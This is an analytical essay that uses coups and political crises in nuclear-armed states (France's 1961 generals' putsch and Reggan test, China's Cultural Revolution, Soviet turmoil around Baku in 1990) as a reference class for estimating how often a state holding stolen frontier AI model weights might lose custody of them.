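# How Often Nuclear-Armed States Fall into Turmoil, and What That Implies for Stolen AI Models

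## Why compare states that steal AI models with nuclear-armed states?

A state that steals an advanced AI model must then guard it, and may fail to do so during a political crisis. Suppose a government's intelligence service copies a frontier model, one of the most capable available, from the company that trained it. The government wants the model for espionage, weapons research and economic advantage. It doesn't want to cause mass casualties, if only because retaliation could destroy its own cities and army. Some months later, part of that army tries to seize the capital. For three days nobody knows whose orders the guards at the computing center should follow, and a technician leaves with a copy of the model. The copy ends up with a group that wants to cause mass casualties and has no cities that others could threaten in retaliation.

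The technician carries a file of numbers, the model's weights. Training adjusts these numbers over and over until the model's outputs become useful, which for a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, the weights are the end product of that whole investment, and a thief who has them can reproduce the model's capabilities without repeating the research. The thief still needs enough computing power to run the model, but far less than training took. The thief might also run it without any of the developer's safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that once powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very hard.

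There is no list of states that have held a stolen frontier model, so nobody can count how many later lost it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts may still have happened, since a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet. Security reviewers consider OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, as Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026).

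### Reference classes and base rates

When an event has no precedent, forecasters start with a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to inform the forecast. They calculate the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in those cases, and then adjust it for the details of the new case.

In a hypothetical example, 40 states are each observed for 25 years and have 20 coup attempts between them. That is 20 attempts in 1,000 years of observation, or a base rate of about 2 percent a year. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a state would put the chance of at least one attempt over the next five years at 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 percent. If the forecaster then learns that the army has gone unpaid for months, the estimate should rise from that starting point, though how far is a matter of judgment.

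Every country belongs to many classes at once, and the forecast depends on which one the forecaster chooses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that coup attempts come at 2 percent a year among all states, 4 percent among autocracies and 1 percent among nuclear-armed states. The five-year chance of a coup attempt in a nuclear-armed autocracy is then about 10, 18 or 5 percent, depending on the class. This is the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them, and a class containing only this country in this year has no past cases at all. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its arsenal, so one disputed episode can noticeably change the rate for nuclear-armed states.

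### The case for the nuclear class

Most states could not steal a frontier AI model or run one for long. That takes a capable intelligence service and large data centers, so the states that could do it are likely to be richer, with stronger institutions and probably fewer coups. A coup rate based on all states would be fairly precise, because it would draw on hundreds of attempts, but it would mostly describe states that could not steal and run a model. The nuclear-armed states also include China, which has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and is the one country that Faisal names as a source of the hacking threat.

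A better reason for choosing nuclear-armed states is that they have had a closely guarded and dangerous asset to protect. Most governments never have, so coup statistics for all states can show how often governments fall but not what happens to such an asset when they do. Nuclear weapons are secret, highly prized, centrally guarded and in very few hands, as a stolen frontier model presumably would be. Nuclear-armed states also guard designs and documents, which are closer in form to a file of model weights than a bomb is.

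It is less clear whether people fighting for power would care as much about a stolen model as about a bomb. In *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais 2013), the political scientist Peter Feaver reviewed four historical crises and concluded that custody and control of the weapons symbolized who governed in every case. A stolen model might also become such a symbol, or it might be so secret that the people fighting for power do not know it exists.

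So the comparison with nuclear-armed states is a hypothesis to test, and there are serious objections to it. Henry Sokolski, who directs a nonproliferation institute in Washington, argues in the preface to the same volume that each crisis was so unusual that it is hard to draw useful recommendations from it, partly because governments kept control of their arsenals by technical means that belonged to their era. That seems to be a bigger problem for policy recommendations than for a base rate, since one can count coups without believing that the same safeguards would work again. Sokolski's other point is more troublesome. The outcome of each crisis depended on what a few individuals intended, and they may since have had reason to embellish or lie. Whether an episode was a close call often depends on what the plotters meant to do with the weapons, and in many cases the evidence for that comes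 from the plotters themselves.

### What counts as acute turmoil

The base rate also depends on what counts as acute turmoil. Here, it means an attempted or successful seizure of central power by force or the threat of force, an armed mutiny, a breakdown of central authority over the army or the regions, or the breakup of the state. Pakistan's coup of October 1999 counts even though it was bloodless (commentary in Defense News, 1999).

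These events are relevant because the people guarding the state's most dangerous property may stop obeying orders, run away, or start obeying someone new. In an ordinary political crisis, such as an impeachment, a disputed election or a general strike, officers may despise the government, but they still know who it is and follow its orders.

A change of leader alone does not put command of the weapons in dispute either, even when it is sudden or clumsy. After a gunman shot President Reagan in March 1981, his nuclear authentication codes ended up in an FBI evidence bag. Two months later, France's newly elected president, François Mitterrand, left his launch codes at home in the previous day's suit. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, includes both incidents in a list of more than two dozen nuclear lapses that opens the volume he edited with Sokolski. Both were alarming, but nobody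 in either country was contesting who commanded the weapons.

War between states is a different danger, because the threat comes from outside and states usually respond by bringing their weapons closer to readiness. If a lost war provokes a coup, only the coup counts as turmoil.

It is not always clear what counts as turmoil. Tertrais also includes "major institutional crises", a looser category that covers France in 1958, two years before its first nuclear test. China's Cultural Revolution, the mass political campaign that began in 1966, counts because central authority over parts of the army and the provinces broke down, even though it was not a coup. Struggles among a dictator's aides are the hardest to classify. They count only if someone uses or threatens force or if units refuse orders, and outsiders may not learn of either for decades. Insiders can also sell secrets in quiet years,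 so turmoil adds to a risk that already exists.

### Custody, control of use and the always/never dilemma

In a crisis, a government can lose custody of its weapons or control of their use. Custody is the physical possession and guarding of weapons, materials or files. The US Department of Defense handbook *Nuclear Surety* defines it as responsibility for controlling the movement and transfer of a weapon and access to it. Control of use is the authority and technical ability to order and carry out a launch or detonation. A group can have one without the other. For example, a mutinous battalion may hold a bunker full of bombs that it cannot set off, while plotters in the capital may have the launch codes but no warheads.

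A permissive action link is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. In 1960 a congressional committee found that the only protection for American nuclear weapons in Europe was a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Tertrais traces the United States' introduction of the locks to that discovery.

Modern versions of these locks allow only a few attempts at the code. Even so, they only delay use, as Narang stresses in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019); bypassing one is difficult but possible for people with enough time and skill. The US Department of Defense's standing directive, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), describes use control as measures that "prevent or delay unauthorized use", where "prevent" means only to minimize the possibility. A stolen AI model would ordinarily have no such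 lock. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it, so having custody of the model is nearly the same as controlling its use.

Launch briefcases cause a good deal of confusion, because people take them for the trigger. The American one, the "football", holds a book of strike options. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, reconstruct what would happen after the president chose one:

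- The president contacts the military command center at the Pentagon. An officer there issues a challenge code, and the president answers with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This proves that the caller is entitled to give the order.
- The center sends out a message of about 150 characters with the chosen plan, the timing and the codes that unlock missiles and warheads.
- At least two people at the receiving end check the message against a sealed card from their own safe. For a land-based missile, four officers in two separate launch capsules then normally turn their keys together.

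The Russian briefcase, the Cheget, is instead a communication device through which the leadership can send its permission to the General Staff, which holds the launch codes. According to Lewis and Tertrais, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. More generally, they find that in most if not all nuclear-armed states, the people with legal authority to order nuclear use rank much higher than those who can physically carry it out. Someone who grabs a briefcase therefore gains part of the authority but still needs many other people to cooperate.

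All these arrangements are compromises between two demands that Feaver calls "always" and "never". The weapons should always fire when the legitimate leader orders it, and they should never fire otherwise. No state can fully meet both demands, because "always" requires spreading the weapons out, keeping them moving, and giving commanders the means to act if the capital is destroyed, while "never" requires keeping the weapons in a few fixed places and withholding the codes. Tertrais thinks that in practice procedures have tended to err toward "always". Until the early 1990s, for instance, American missile submarine commanders could technically launch without outside input.

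States also shift over time between keeping the ability to use the weapons at the center, which political scientists call "assertive" control, and handing it to people in the field, which they call "delegative" control. In Narang's view, every state delegates eventually, and the useful question is when. He thinks Pakistan keeps tight central control in peacetime but would probably loosen it early in a war with India, because it could not rely on its communications surviving. The timing of a mutiny therefore matters a lot. Mutineers might find disassembled weapons in storage in a quiet year, but complete ones in the hands of field units during a war scare. A government with a stolen model would face a milder version of the same choice, because letting more ministries use the model would also let more people copy it.

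### Earlier studies of the question

Lewis Dunn drew attention to the problem in a 1978 article on what he called the "nuclear coup d'état". He observed that most of the countries then likely to seek the bomb had already had a military coup or an attempted one. In such countries, he suggested, access to nuclear weapons could become "a sought-after source of power and bargaining leverage" in domestic politics, whether or not anyone detonated one.

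Leonard Spector gave the subject a chapter in *Going nuclear* (1987), an annual survey of nuclear proliferation for the Carnegie Endowment. According to Tertrais's summary, Spector concluded that nuclear weapons can change hands when political control shifts over the territory where they are kept, and that a radical government could plausibly take power and inherit them. He thought preventing this would be difficult and perhaps impossible. Spector acknowledged that it had not yet happened, but said the main elements of the scenario all had precedents.

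Tertrais holds that later events in the Soviet Union, Russia and Pakistan proved Spector right. That is fair for the claim about territory, since the Soviet breakup left nuclear weapons in four successor states. The claim about radical governments is harder to judge, because Spector said only that such an inheritance was "not implausible", and it is difficult to see what could have proved him wrong.

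Evidence was thin throughout this period. When Feaver wrote *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* in the winter of 1992–93, reliable data on how new nuclear states controlled their weapons were so scarce that he deduced a framework from the pressures such states would face. Almost three decades later, Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, still regarded the frameworks of Feaver and the political scientist Scott Sagan as the most direct attempts to explain how these states control their weapons. Interest revived after events such as the 1999 coup in Pakistan, when the Defense News commentary warned that future revolts there could involve nuclear arms.

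For the 2013 volume, Sokolski and Tertrais commissioned histories of France, China, Pakistan, and the Soviet Union and its successors, and asked each author how political instability had affected the security and control of the country's nuclear weapons. Tertrais, writing on France, and Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier writing on Pakistan, concluded that the danger had been smaller than many believed. But Nikolai Sokov, writing on the Soviet Union, and Mark Stokes, writing on China, described episodes more disturbing than the familiar accounts.

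Feaver compared all four histories with what optimists and pessimists about nuclear proliferation had predicted. Optimists expected that apparent near misses would prove less dangerous on closer inspection, and that command systems would be strained but not fail. Pessimists expected hasty improvisation and a heavy dependence on the reliability of individuals. He found evidence for both views, though he thought the Soviet and French cases favored the pessimists. He also cites Sagan's analogy of an airline passenger who lands safely after a wing cracks and the engines fail, and who is glad to be alive but does not praise the airplane. With so few crises on record, it is hard to tell whether the safe outcomes came from sound command systems or from luck.

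None of this yet provides the annual base rate needed for a forecast about stolen models. Tertrais's count, four of the nine states he lists as having built nuclear weapons, is a share of states over the whole nuclear age. The forecast needs an annual rate because a stolen model may stay ahead of freely available ones for only a short time.

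## What happened to the bomb in France's 1961 coup and China's Cultural Revolution?

The reliability of an annual rate depends on the episodes it is based on. The two oldest are the attempted coup against the French government in April 1961 and the first years of China's Cultural Revolution. Both happened early in the country's nuclear program. France had tested its first nuclear device only fourteen months before the coup attempt, and China had been testing for less than two years when the Cultural Revolution began. The episodes are relevant to stolen AI models because a state that had just stolen one would also be a beginner, with untried procedures and few people it trusted. Both are often retold as examples of nuclear danger, and parts of the usual accounts are wrong.

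### Four days at Reggan

By early 1961 about 480,000 French soldiers were in Algeria, most of them fighting to keep it French. The army had helped President Charles de Gaulle return to power in 1958, and many officers expected him to keep Algeria. Instead he won a referendum on Algerian self-determination in January 1961 and began to speak of a sovereign Algerian state. On the night of 21–22 April, four generals led by Maurice Challe, a former commander of French forces in Algeria, seized Algiers. They soon had the support of about 25,000 troops.

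Far to the south, near the Saharan town of Reggan, France was preparing its fourth nuclear test. General Jean Thiry ran the tests and answered to the defense ministry and the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which built the devices. A Colonel Celerier ran the site. He answered to Paris for the tests but to the regional Sahara command for defense and public order, and the base got its supplies from Algiers. The coup therefore split the base's chain of command.

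The test had a place in the calendar well before the coup, as Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire* also points out. An order of 30 March allowed it to go ahead from 24 April, and the CEA then put it off until 1 May because the device was not ready. Tertrais, in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais, pieced together what happened next from memoirs, interviews and a CEA document, which do not entirely agree:

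- **Saturday 22 April.** De Gaulle met his prime minister at 9:00 a.m., and by 11:30 Paris was talking to Reggan about firing early. Jean Bellec, an officer at the base, remembered a decision that day to fire on Monday. The CEA document dates the formal order to Sunday. At some point that weekend Challe telephoned Thiry, a fellow air force general, and asked him not to set off the device: "keep it for us, it will always be useful." Thiry reportedly replied, "Yes, yes, we'll see."
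- **Sunday 23 April.** General Gustave Mentré, who commanded the Sahara region, sided with the rebels, and his headquarters told every unit in the region to obey Challe. That evening Paris asked its ambassador in Morocco to warn the king that a test was imminent. The forecast for Monday's winds was bad, and Tuesday's was better.
- **Monday 24 April.** Thiry confirmed the test for dawn on Tuesday, if he had not already done so the day before. A heavily guarded convoy set off for the test tower, some 50 kilometers away, with nothing on board. A CEA engineer drove the nuclear part of the device there in a Citroën 2CV, a small, cheap car designed for French farmers.
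- **Tuesday 25 April.** At 3:00 a.m. the base cut its communications with Algiers so that the rebels could not announce the test first. The device exploded at 6:05. The four generals had given up at about 2:00, but nobody at Reggan knew that until late in the evening.

The car has made the story famous. According to Bellec, the 2CV was used because its suspension was excellent and the load was delicate.

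Thiry's hesitation is harder to explain. Some witnesses thought he sided with the rebels for a day and then changed his mind. Others thought he was being vague on purpose. Pierre Billaud, the CEA engineer in charge of the device, suspected him of using the wind forecast as an excuse to wait and see who would win. Thiry also could not be sure which side the soldiers around him were on. A planned exercise had brought 424 of them to the site, and some of the units there more or less openly sympathized with the coup. Celerier kept the armored forces out in the desert sun, supposedly for training.

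The test went badly as an experiment. According to an official report that leaked in 2010, it yielded between 0.7 and 1.2 kilotons, while the designers had expected 6 to 18. (A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT.) The neutrons that should have started the chain reaction did not arrive at the right moment. There are two accounts of why, and in both the test was rushed. Billaud blamed heat and sand winds, which he said triggered the neutrons five microseconds early, and he thought that in normal circumstances Thiry should have postponed the test. Jean-Damien Pô, who wrote a history of the CEA's military work, holds that technicians had not finished preparing that part of the device when the order came.

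### Why France fired early

Donald Brennan, an American strategist, put the story into circulation in 1968, when he wrote that France had fired the device to keep it out of rebel hands. His source was an unnamed senior official of the French nuclear establishment. That became the usual version, and Arms Control Wonk (2012) retells it, saying that French scientists raced to detonate the device before the generals got a working weapon. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert, had also repeated the story, but after talking to former French intelligence officials he concluded that it had never happened, and said so in a 2008 book.

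Jenkins's version is the easiest to reject. The CEA document shows that the test was planned for 1 May, but that an order came during the coup to fire on or after 24 April. Billaud recalled that the president's office intervened twice to speed up the test, when one approval was normal. Jenkins's informants may not have known this.

Tertrais, unlike Brennan, thinks de Gaulle wanted to show the rebels, the army and the rest of the world who was in charge. De Gaulle expected the coup to last three days, so a demonstration had to come quickly. If he had feared that the device would be captured, he could have had it destroyed at once, at any hour. Instead, the base waited for dawn, when the measuring instruments worked best, and went ahead with the military exercise and two small side experiments as planned.

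Tertrais also cites three witnesses who were close to de Gaulle, all speaking some thirty years later. Pierre Messmer, the defense minister in 1961, said in one interview that de Gaulle meant to "give a lesson to the rebels". But at a seminar in 1992 he said that he knew of no rebel pressure to stop the test, and that he himself had told the base to keep to the planned date. His statements support both Tertrais and Jenkins, so they don't help either much. The other two witnesses, an aide to Messmer and an aide to de Gaulle, are more consistent. The argument about timing does not depend on any of the three.

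The people at Reggan had different motives. Jean Viard, the head of the technical team, feared that the rebels in Algiers would use the device to bargain with the government in Paris, and he and his colleagues pressed Thiry to detonate it. Yves Rocard, one of the founders of the French program, wrote that the test was meant to leave no atomic bomb at the site. Tertrais accepts that fear of capture was part of Thiry's own reason for going ahead. Brennan therefore seems to have been roughly right about the motives of the people at the base but wrong about the president's.

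### Could the rebels have taken the device?

Tertrais concludes that the device was never really at risk. There is no sign that the generals planned to seize it, and Challe's telephone call looks like an afterthought. To take the base by force, they would have had to fly perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 men about 1,000 miles from the coast while they needed their six reliable regiments to hold the main cities.

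The rebels could hardly have used the device anyway. The nuclear part and the conventional explosives were in separate stores, 200 to 300 meters apart. Automatic machinery in the test tower did the final assembly, and the military held the key that started it. The device wasn't designed to be moved or to explode anywhere else. The rebels would have had custody of the device but no way to use it, though custody might still have had symbolic value for them. Billaud thought Challe mainly wanted to assert his authority over the Sahara.

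These arguments are persuasive about the risk of a raid. But Tertrais also observes that the rebels' best way to get the device was to win the coup, which would have put the base under their command along with the rest of the army in Algeria. If so, the device's safety depended on the government's survival, and the claim that it was "never really at risk" relies on knowing that the coup would collapse in three days. The garrison would not have held out for long, since the dedicated guard seems to have been one company of soldiers and a platoon of gendarmes, with another company 50 kilometers away.

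André Rossfelder, who ran the rebels' radio station, wrote that on the evening of 22 April he heard that the device, without its detonator, was still in a military warehouse in the port of Algiers. When he tried to confirm this, an officer told him it had already gone to Reggan. If the first report was right, the rebels briefly had custody of the device and let it leave Algiers. Tertrais mentions the claim in a note without endorsing it, and no other witness in his account supports it.

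### The Cultural Revolution reaches the weapons plant

China's crisis lasted for years, and the evidence about it is weaker. Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in May 1966, ostensibly to deepen socialism but largely to crush his critics in the leadership. He called on young radicals, the Red Guards, to attack "revisionists", and by early 1967 the campaign had spread to the army.

China designed and built its warheads at a plant near Haiyan, in the western province of Qinghai, and tested them at Lop Nor in neighboring Xinjiang. A separate military unit called 22 Base stored the finished warheads in a tunnel in Qinghai and answered to the army's defense science commission. The new missile force, the Second Artillery, did not control warheads in peacetime. Marshal Nie Rongzhen led the entire weapons program.

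In September 1966 the engineers at the plant split into rival factions, one of them aligned with the radicals, according to Mark Stokes's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais. The turmoil mostly caused delays. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang 2024) describes how work on the first two-stage hydrogen device fell behind schedule as the movement spread. The designers settled the final plan only in November, for a test on 28 December. Work on submarine reactors fared worse. Two years after work began on a prototype, builders had finished only the earth and rock work for the main building and none of the 14 laboratories, according to China's official nuclear history, translated in JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988).

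Official statements gave the opposite impression. The communiqué on the December test, printed in Peking Review (1967), congratulated the workers and soldiers on a success "urged on by the great proletarian cultural revolution". An outsider who took this at face value could easily conclude that radicals were driving the program.

### The missile test of October 1966

On 27 October 1966 China fired a DF-2 missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead across its own territory. The missile flew 894 kilometers to Lop Nor and the warhead exploded 569 meters above the target, according to Our China Story's *China's first nuclear-armed missile successfully detonated*. The flight path passed over populated areas.

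Stokes describes this as a risky launch by the Second Artillery, inspired by radical calls to speed up the weapons program, and says that to some it "appeared" unauthorized. In 2014 an American journalist went further and wrote that Red Guards had launched the missile themselves, perhaps without authorization. Gregory Kulacki, then an East Asia specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced the mistake to Stokes's chapter. His *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (2015) shows from Chinese histories that Premier Zhou Enlai chaired the 11 March 1966 meeting that approved the test, before the Cultural Revolution began. Mao and Zhou authorized the launch and Nie supervised it.

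Soon after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, Zhou told two of the program's managers that the leadership had decided to test a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966, according to a book extract in ThePrint. The leaders knew the test was dangerous. At the March meeting, Zhou said that if the worst happened it would be a crime against the Chinese people, and those present left without applauding. The leaders went ahead because they wanted a usable deterrent quickly and, unlike the United States, could not run such a test over the open ocean.

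Stokes's only source for the launch is an excerpt from Nie's memoirs, published in *Beijing Review* in 1985. The passage Stokes quotes is about what would happen if the warhead exploded early or missed, which Nie called "too ghastly to contemplate", and not about who approved the launch. According to Kulacki, the excerpt describes a careful process that ended with Mao and Zhou's approval. Stokes also cites *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), a history by John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai, but as background on how the Cultural Revolution affected the program, not as evidence that the launch lacked approval. His own chapter gives another reason to doubt that it did, because if the missile force had no control over warheads, it could not have fired one unless somebody outside the force handed it over.

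An unauthorized launch would also have broken with the way China ran its tests. Zhou's 1964 letter to Mao and the other leaders (*Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al*) proposed a window of 15 to 20 October for the first test and let the commanders at the site choose the day by the weather. France did much the same at Reggan. Zhang describes a committee under Zhou that approved China's hydrogen bomb program and received test plans a year or more ahead.

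All this evidence comes from published Chinese sources, many of them official, and Kulacki concedes that the archives behind them are closed. Researchers can still learn a good deal from such sources. Zhang (2025) uses them in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* to examine the purpose and technical details of each Chinese test. Nie had reason to present the launch as orderly, since radicals in the laboratories had challenged his leadership. But several accounts agree that the decision came before the Cultural Revolution, and nobody has produced a document that suggests otherwise, so the claim that the launch was unauthorized should be dropped.

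There is better evidence for a danger on the railway. Red Guards were commandeering trains all over China that autumn, and officials feared that they would seize the train due to carry the warheads from Qinghai to the test site. The leaders of the plant telephoned Zhou for help, and Nie asked him for an order banning posters, denunciation meetings and mass protests inside the nuclear complex. The officials worried mainly about delay, but a crowd that seized the train would also have had custody of live nuclear warheads, perhaps without knowing it.

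### Threats to the sites and the killings in Xining

In January 1967 a radical group from a military institute in Harbin, led by Mao's nephew Mao Yuanxin, tried to occupy nuclear facilities by force. Nie ordered troops or officials to intercept the group. Stokes, who reports this, does not specify which facilities the group targeted or how close it got, so it is hard to judge how serious the attempt was.

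Wang Enmao, the military commander and party chief of Xinjiang, reportedly warned that he would take over the Lop Nor test site if Mao did not restrain the Red Guards. Stokes dates this to February 1967 and treats it as an open threat. Tertrais, in the introduction to the same volume, puts it around December 1966 and writes only that Wang "is believed" to have made an indirect threat, citing Spector. If something like it happened, it is the closest Chinese case to Dunn's idea of nuclear weapons as bargaining leverage. Wang was a powerful official trying to keep revolutionaries out of his region, and he knew Mao cared about the test site.

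The worst violence was in Qinghai, the province where China built and stored its warheads. Radicals, including workers from the warhead plant, had occupied the offices of the provincial newspaper in Xining, the capital. On 23 February 1967 soldiers under the deputy military commander, Zhao Yongfu, stormed the building, killing 169 civilians and injuring 178. The fight was over the newspaper, and nobody seems to have tried to reach the warheads.

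On 5 March, at Nie's urging, Zhou authorized martial law in Qinghai and sent the army to take control of the plant. He put Major General Jia Qianrui, who had surveyed the sites for China's warhead storage, in charge of the committee that enforced martial law.

Three months later, on 17 June, China exploded a 3.3-megaton hydrogen bomb at Lop Nor. The program did hurry this test, but to beat France. Zhang recounts that the test was due on 1 October until one of the scientific leaders guessed that France would test its own hydrogen bomb that year. The designers then moved the date up to 1 July, and the race with France helped to calm the quarrels among them. The plant made two hydrogen bombs and stored one as a spare, so there was a complete hydrogen bomb in the same province as Xining less than four months after the killings there.

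Military control did not protect the people who made the weapons. Between 1969 and 1971, the persecution affected about 80 percent of the managers in the nuclear research and production complex and about 90 percent of its senior and mid-level scientists and technicians, according to Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*. Wu Jilin, the director of the Qinghai base, was among those killed. Investigators detained others on invented charges of belonging to secret assassination and sabotage groups. Even if a state keeps its warheads under guard, persecuting its weapons experts may give them strong reasons to leave.

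### Was the December 1967 test rushed?

Tertrais says another Chinese test, in December 1967, failed because of a "hasty detonation". He cites it and the French test at Reggan as evidence that turmoil and threats to test sites can lead a government to test early. The claim goes back to Spector's 1987 book.

The evidence for the failure itself is good. A 1972 US Defense Intelligence Agency table, available from the Federation of American Scientists, lists the 24 December test with a yield of 15 to 25 kilotons and the remark "Two-stage failure". The bomb tested successfully in June was more than a hundred times as powerful. Beijing was unusually quiet about the December test, and Time reported that this led some observers to suspect a partial dud.

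The failure of China's December 1967 test does not show that it was rushed. Wang's threat to Lop Nor was at least ten months old by then, and the warhead plant had been under military control since March. Stokes's chapter on China in the volume does not mention the test. New designs also fail for technical reasons, and *Time* suggested that this one might have been an attempt at a bomb small enough for a missile. For Reggan, there are dated orders, a postponed schedule and participants who remember the pressure to fire, but there is no comparable evidence for the Chinese test. Of the two cases, only France supports Tertrais's generalization.

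### Lin Biao's alert

On 18 October 1969 the defense minister, Lin Biao, ordered the army onto higher alert, citing a possible Soviet attack. Mao had chosen Lin as his successor only that April. Stokes writes that Lin seems to have given the order without Mao's approval, that Mao was furious, and that the move looked tantamount to a coup. In September 1971 Lin died in a plane crash in Mongolia. The Chinese authorities maintain that he had tried to seize power and was fleeing to the Soviet Union, but the details remain unclear, as 19FortyFive's *What Happens When a Nuclear Weapons State Faces a Coup* notes.

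The alert is weak evidence of a plot. Chinese and Soviet troops had clashed on the border that year, and Zhao writes that Mao was so worried about a Soviet nuclear strike that he led the drafting of a directive telling the army to prepare for early, large-scale and nuclear war. Lin's order to raise readiness fit that policy, even if he should have asked first. Much of the case against him also comes from the side that won. In another memoir excerpt, published in Beijing Review (1985), Nie accused Lin of scheming to drive the army's top leaders out of Beijing in 1968 and 1969. The magazine introduced the excerpt as showing the difference between Mao's "mistakes" and Lin's "conspiracy", a distinction that suited the party.

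Stokes suggests that the thought of a rival taking control of the warheads might have disturbed Mao, but offers no evidence that Lin tried to do so. 22 Base kept the warheads apart from the missile force, so putting missile units on alert would not by itself have given them warheads. The alert alone does not meet the definition of acute turmoil, because there is no record that anyone used force or refused orders. The alleged 1971 plot would meet it if the official story is true.

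### China moves its warheads into the mountains

Shortly after the killings in Xining, the leadership ordered preparations to move warhead production and storage to safer areas in the interior. By 1969 Jia and a colleague had begun moving the central store to Taibai County, in the Qinling Mountains of Shaanxi province.

Stokes leans toward seeing the move as a direct response to the turmoil, but he admits that there is too little information to be sure. The new site was also farther from the Soviet border, and a 1958 survey had already marked Taibai as a possible reserve. The order seems to have come before the 1969 crisis with the Soviet Union, which favors the unrest as the trigger. In that case, the survey would explain why the leaders chose Taibai. The move may also have been slow, since in October 1971 American intelligence still placed a central warhead store on a ridge about 12 nautical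 miles from the plant in Qinghai.

The system that grew out of this puts much more weight on preventing unauthorized use ("never") than on having weapons ready to fire when ordered ("always"). As Stokes described it in 2013, 22 Base kept most of the warheads at Taibai, and each of the six missile bases held only a handful at a time. A special regiment moved warheads between them by rail and road. Crews mounted them on missiles only when the alert level rose, and perhaps occasionally for training. Orders came from the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, without passing through the General Staff. In 1979 the commission placed 22 Base under the Second Artillery, the missile force, but warhead storage stayed separate from missile operations. A mutinous missile brigade would therefore probably have few or no warheads, while mutineers at the central store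 would have no way to launch the warheads they held.

This security has drawbacks. Warheads are easiest to steal in transit, and the system moves them constantly. A central store is also a tempting target for a first strike. In 1991 the Second Artillery's own analysts complained that few of the engineers responsible for the stockpile's reliability had any hands-on experience inspecting warheads.

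Centralization also does little against a struggle at the top. It protects the arsenal from a rebellious province or brigade by giving a few people in Beijing control over nearly all of it, so a faction that captured the Central Military Commission would take over the whole system in working order. Stokes concedes that physical security cannot protect an arsenal from chaos at the highest level of government. Most of China's later crises have been at that level, from the arrest of Mao's widow and her allies in 1976 to the recent purges of senior officers.

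China may be moving away from storing its warheads apart from its missiles. Zhao cites US government estimates that the country's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2019 to 600 by 2025. He also writes that the army has moved toward launch-under-attack, which means firing back before the enemy's warheads land. A force cannot do that if its own warheads are still in mountain tunnels and have to reach the missiles by train.

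## Who controlled Soviet and Russian nuclear weapons in the crises of 1990 to 2023?

China had most of its warheads in one central store by the end of its turmoil, whereas the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons in almost all of its fifteen republics when its turmoil began. Many were tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for use in battle. Within two years the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, which has happened to no other nuclear-armed state. More participants have talked about these events than about China's, but some spoke anonymously and others had reason to play down their part in a failed coup.

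Nikolai Sokov's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais distinguishes five ways in which a state can lose control of its nuclear weapons. The first two concern custody, and the rest concern control of use:

1. A terrorist group or political movement captures weapons.
2. The state breaks up, so that nobody is sure who owns the weapons, and the people guarding them can choose whom to serve.
3. The leaders entitled to order a launch cannot get their orders through, and their authority may pass to the wrong people.
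4. Officers in direct charge of weapons become able to use them without authorization.
5. Unauthorized people penetrate the command system.

Sokov counts at least four of the five between January 1990 and May 1992, which is a little generous. He has clear examples of the first three: the reported attacks near Baku, the Soviet breakup, and the August 1991 coup, which cut off the president. But he calls the successor states' joint military command only "close to" a case of officers acting on their own, and he admits that it takes "some stretching" to count Ukraine's takeover of missile and bomber units as penetration of the command system. He found no evidence that anyone lost a warhead, though he thinks it was a close call.

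### Baku, January 1990

In January 1990 violence broke out in Baku, the capital of Soviet Azerbaijan, where many members of a loose opposition movement, the Popular Front, wanted independence from Moscow. One radical reportedly promised a rally that he would take control of Soviet nuclear weapons. Sokov collects reports of three incidents, which may have happened at only two places:

- Nationalists attacked an air defense unit that looked after nuclear weapons. They captured its commander and exchanged fire with his men, who had dug trenches in advance, but they did not get the weapons.
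- At a military airfield, at least three bombers were about to fly nuclear weapons to Russia when a crowd, mostly women, children and old men, blocked the runway. The base then heard that trucks or buses full of armed men were on their way. The lead captain had a bomber's cannon fired into the concrete, closer and closer to the crowd, until it scattered. The bombers took off at once.
- Attackers fought for 24 hours to get at nuclear torpedoes on a naval base, and failed.

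The airfield story has the best evidence. A participant told it in an interview in the summer of 1991, and someone from a different agency confirmed the outline that autumn, but Sokov names neither. The story about the air defense unit comes from a 2004 article by the Russian journalist Mikhail Khodarenok. The naval story comes from a 1997 book by Leslie and Andrew Cockburn, and Sokov isn't sure that the Caspian flotilla had nuclear torpedoes, since it faced no major enemy fleet. His figure of four nuclear units in Azerbaijan comes from Russian Wikipedia.

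The aims of the crowd and the armed men are even less certain. People at the airfield were certain that somebody was about to seize the weapons, but the bombers left before any armed men arrived, and Sokov has no account from anyone in the crowd. Other writers tell the story with more confidence than he does. Sokolski's preface to the volume describes a "Russian crowd intent on rushing" the plane. In 2023 Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, wrote in the Taipei Times, without qualification, that dissidents had tried to seize nuclear weapons near Baku. The violence in Baku certainly happened, and an attempt to seize nuclear weapons there is plausible, but the main evidence for such an attempt is one anonymous witness.

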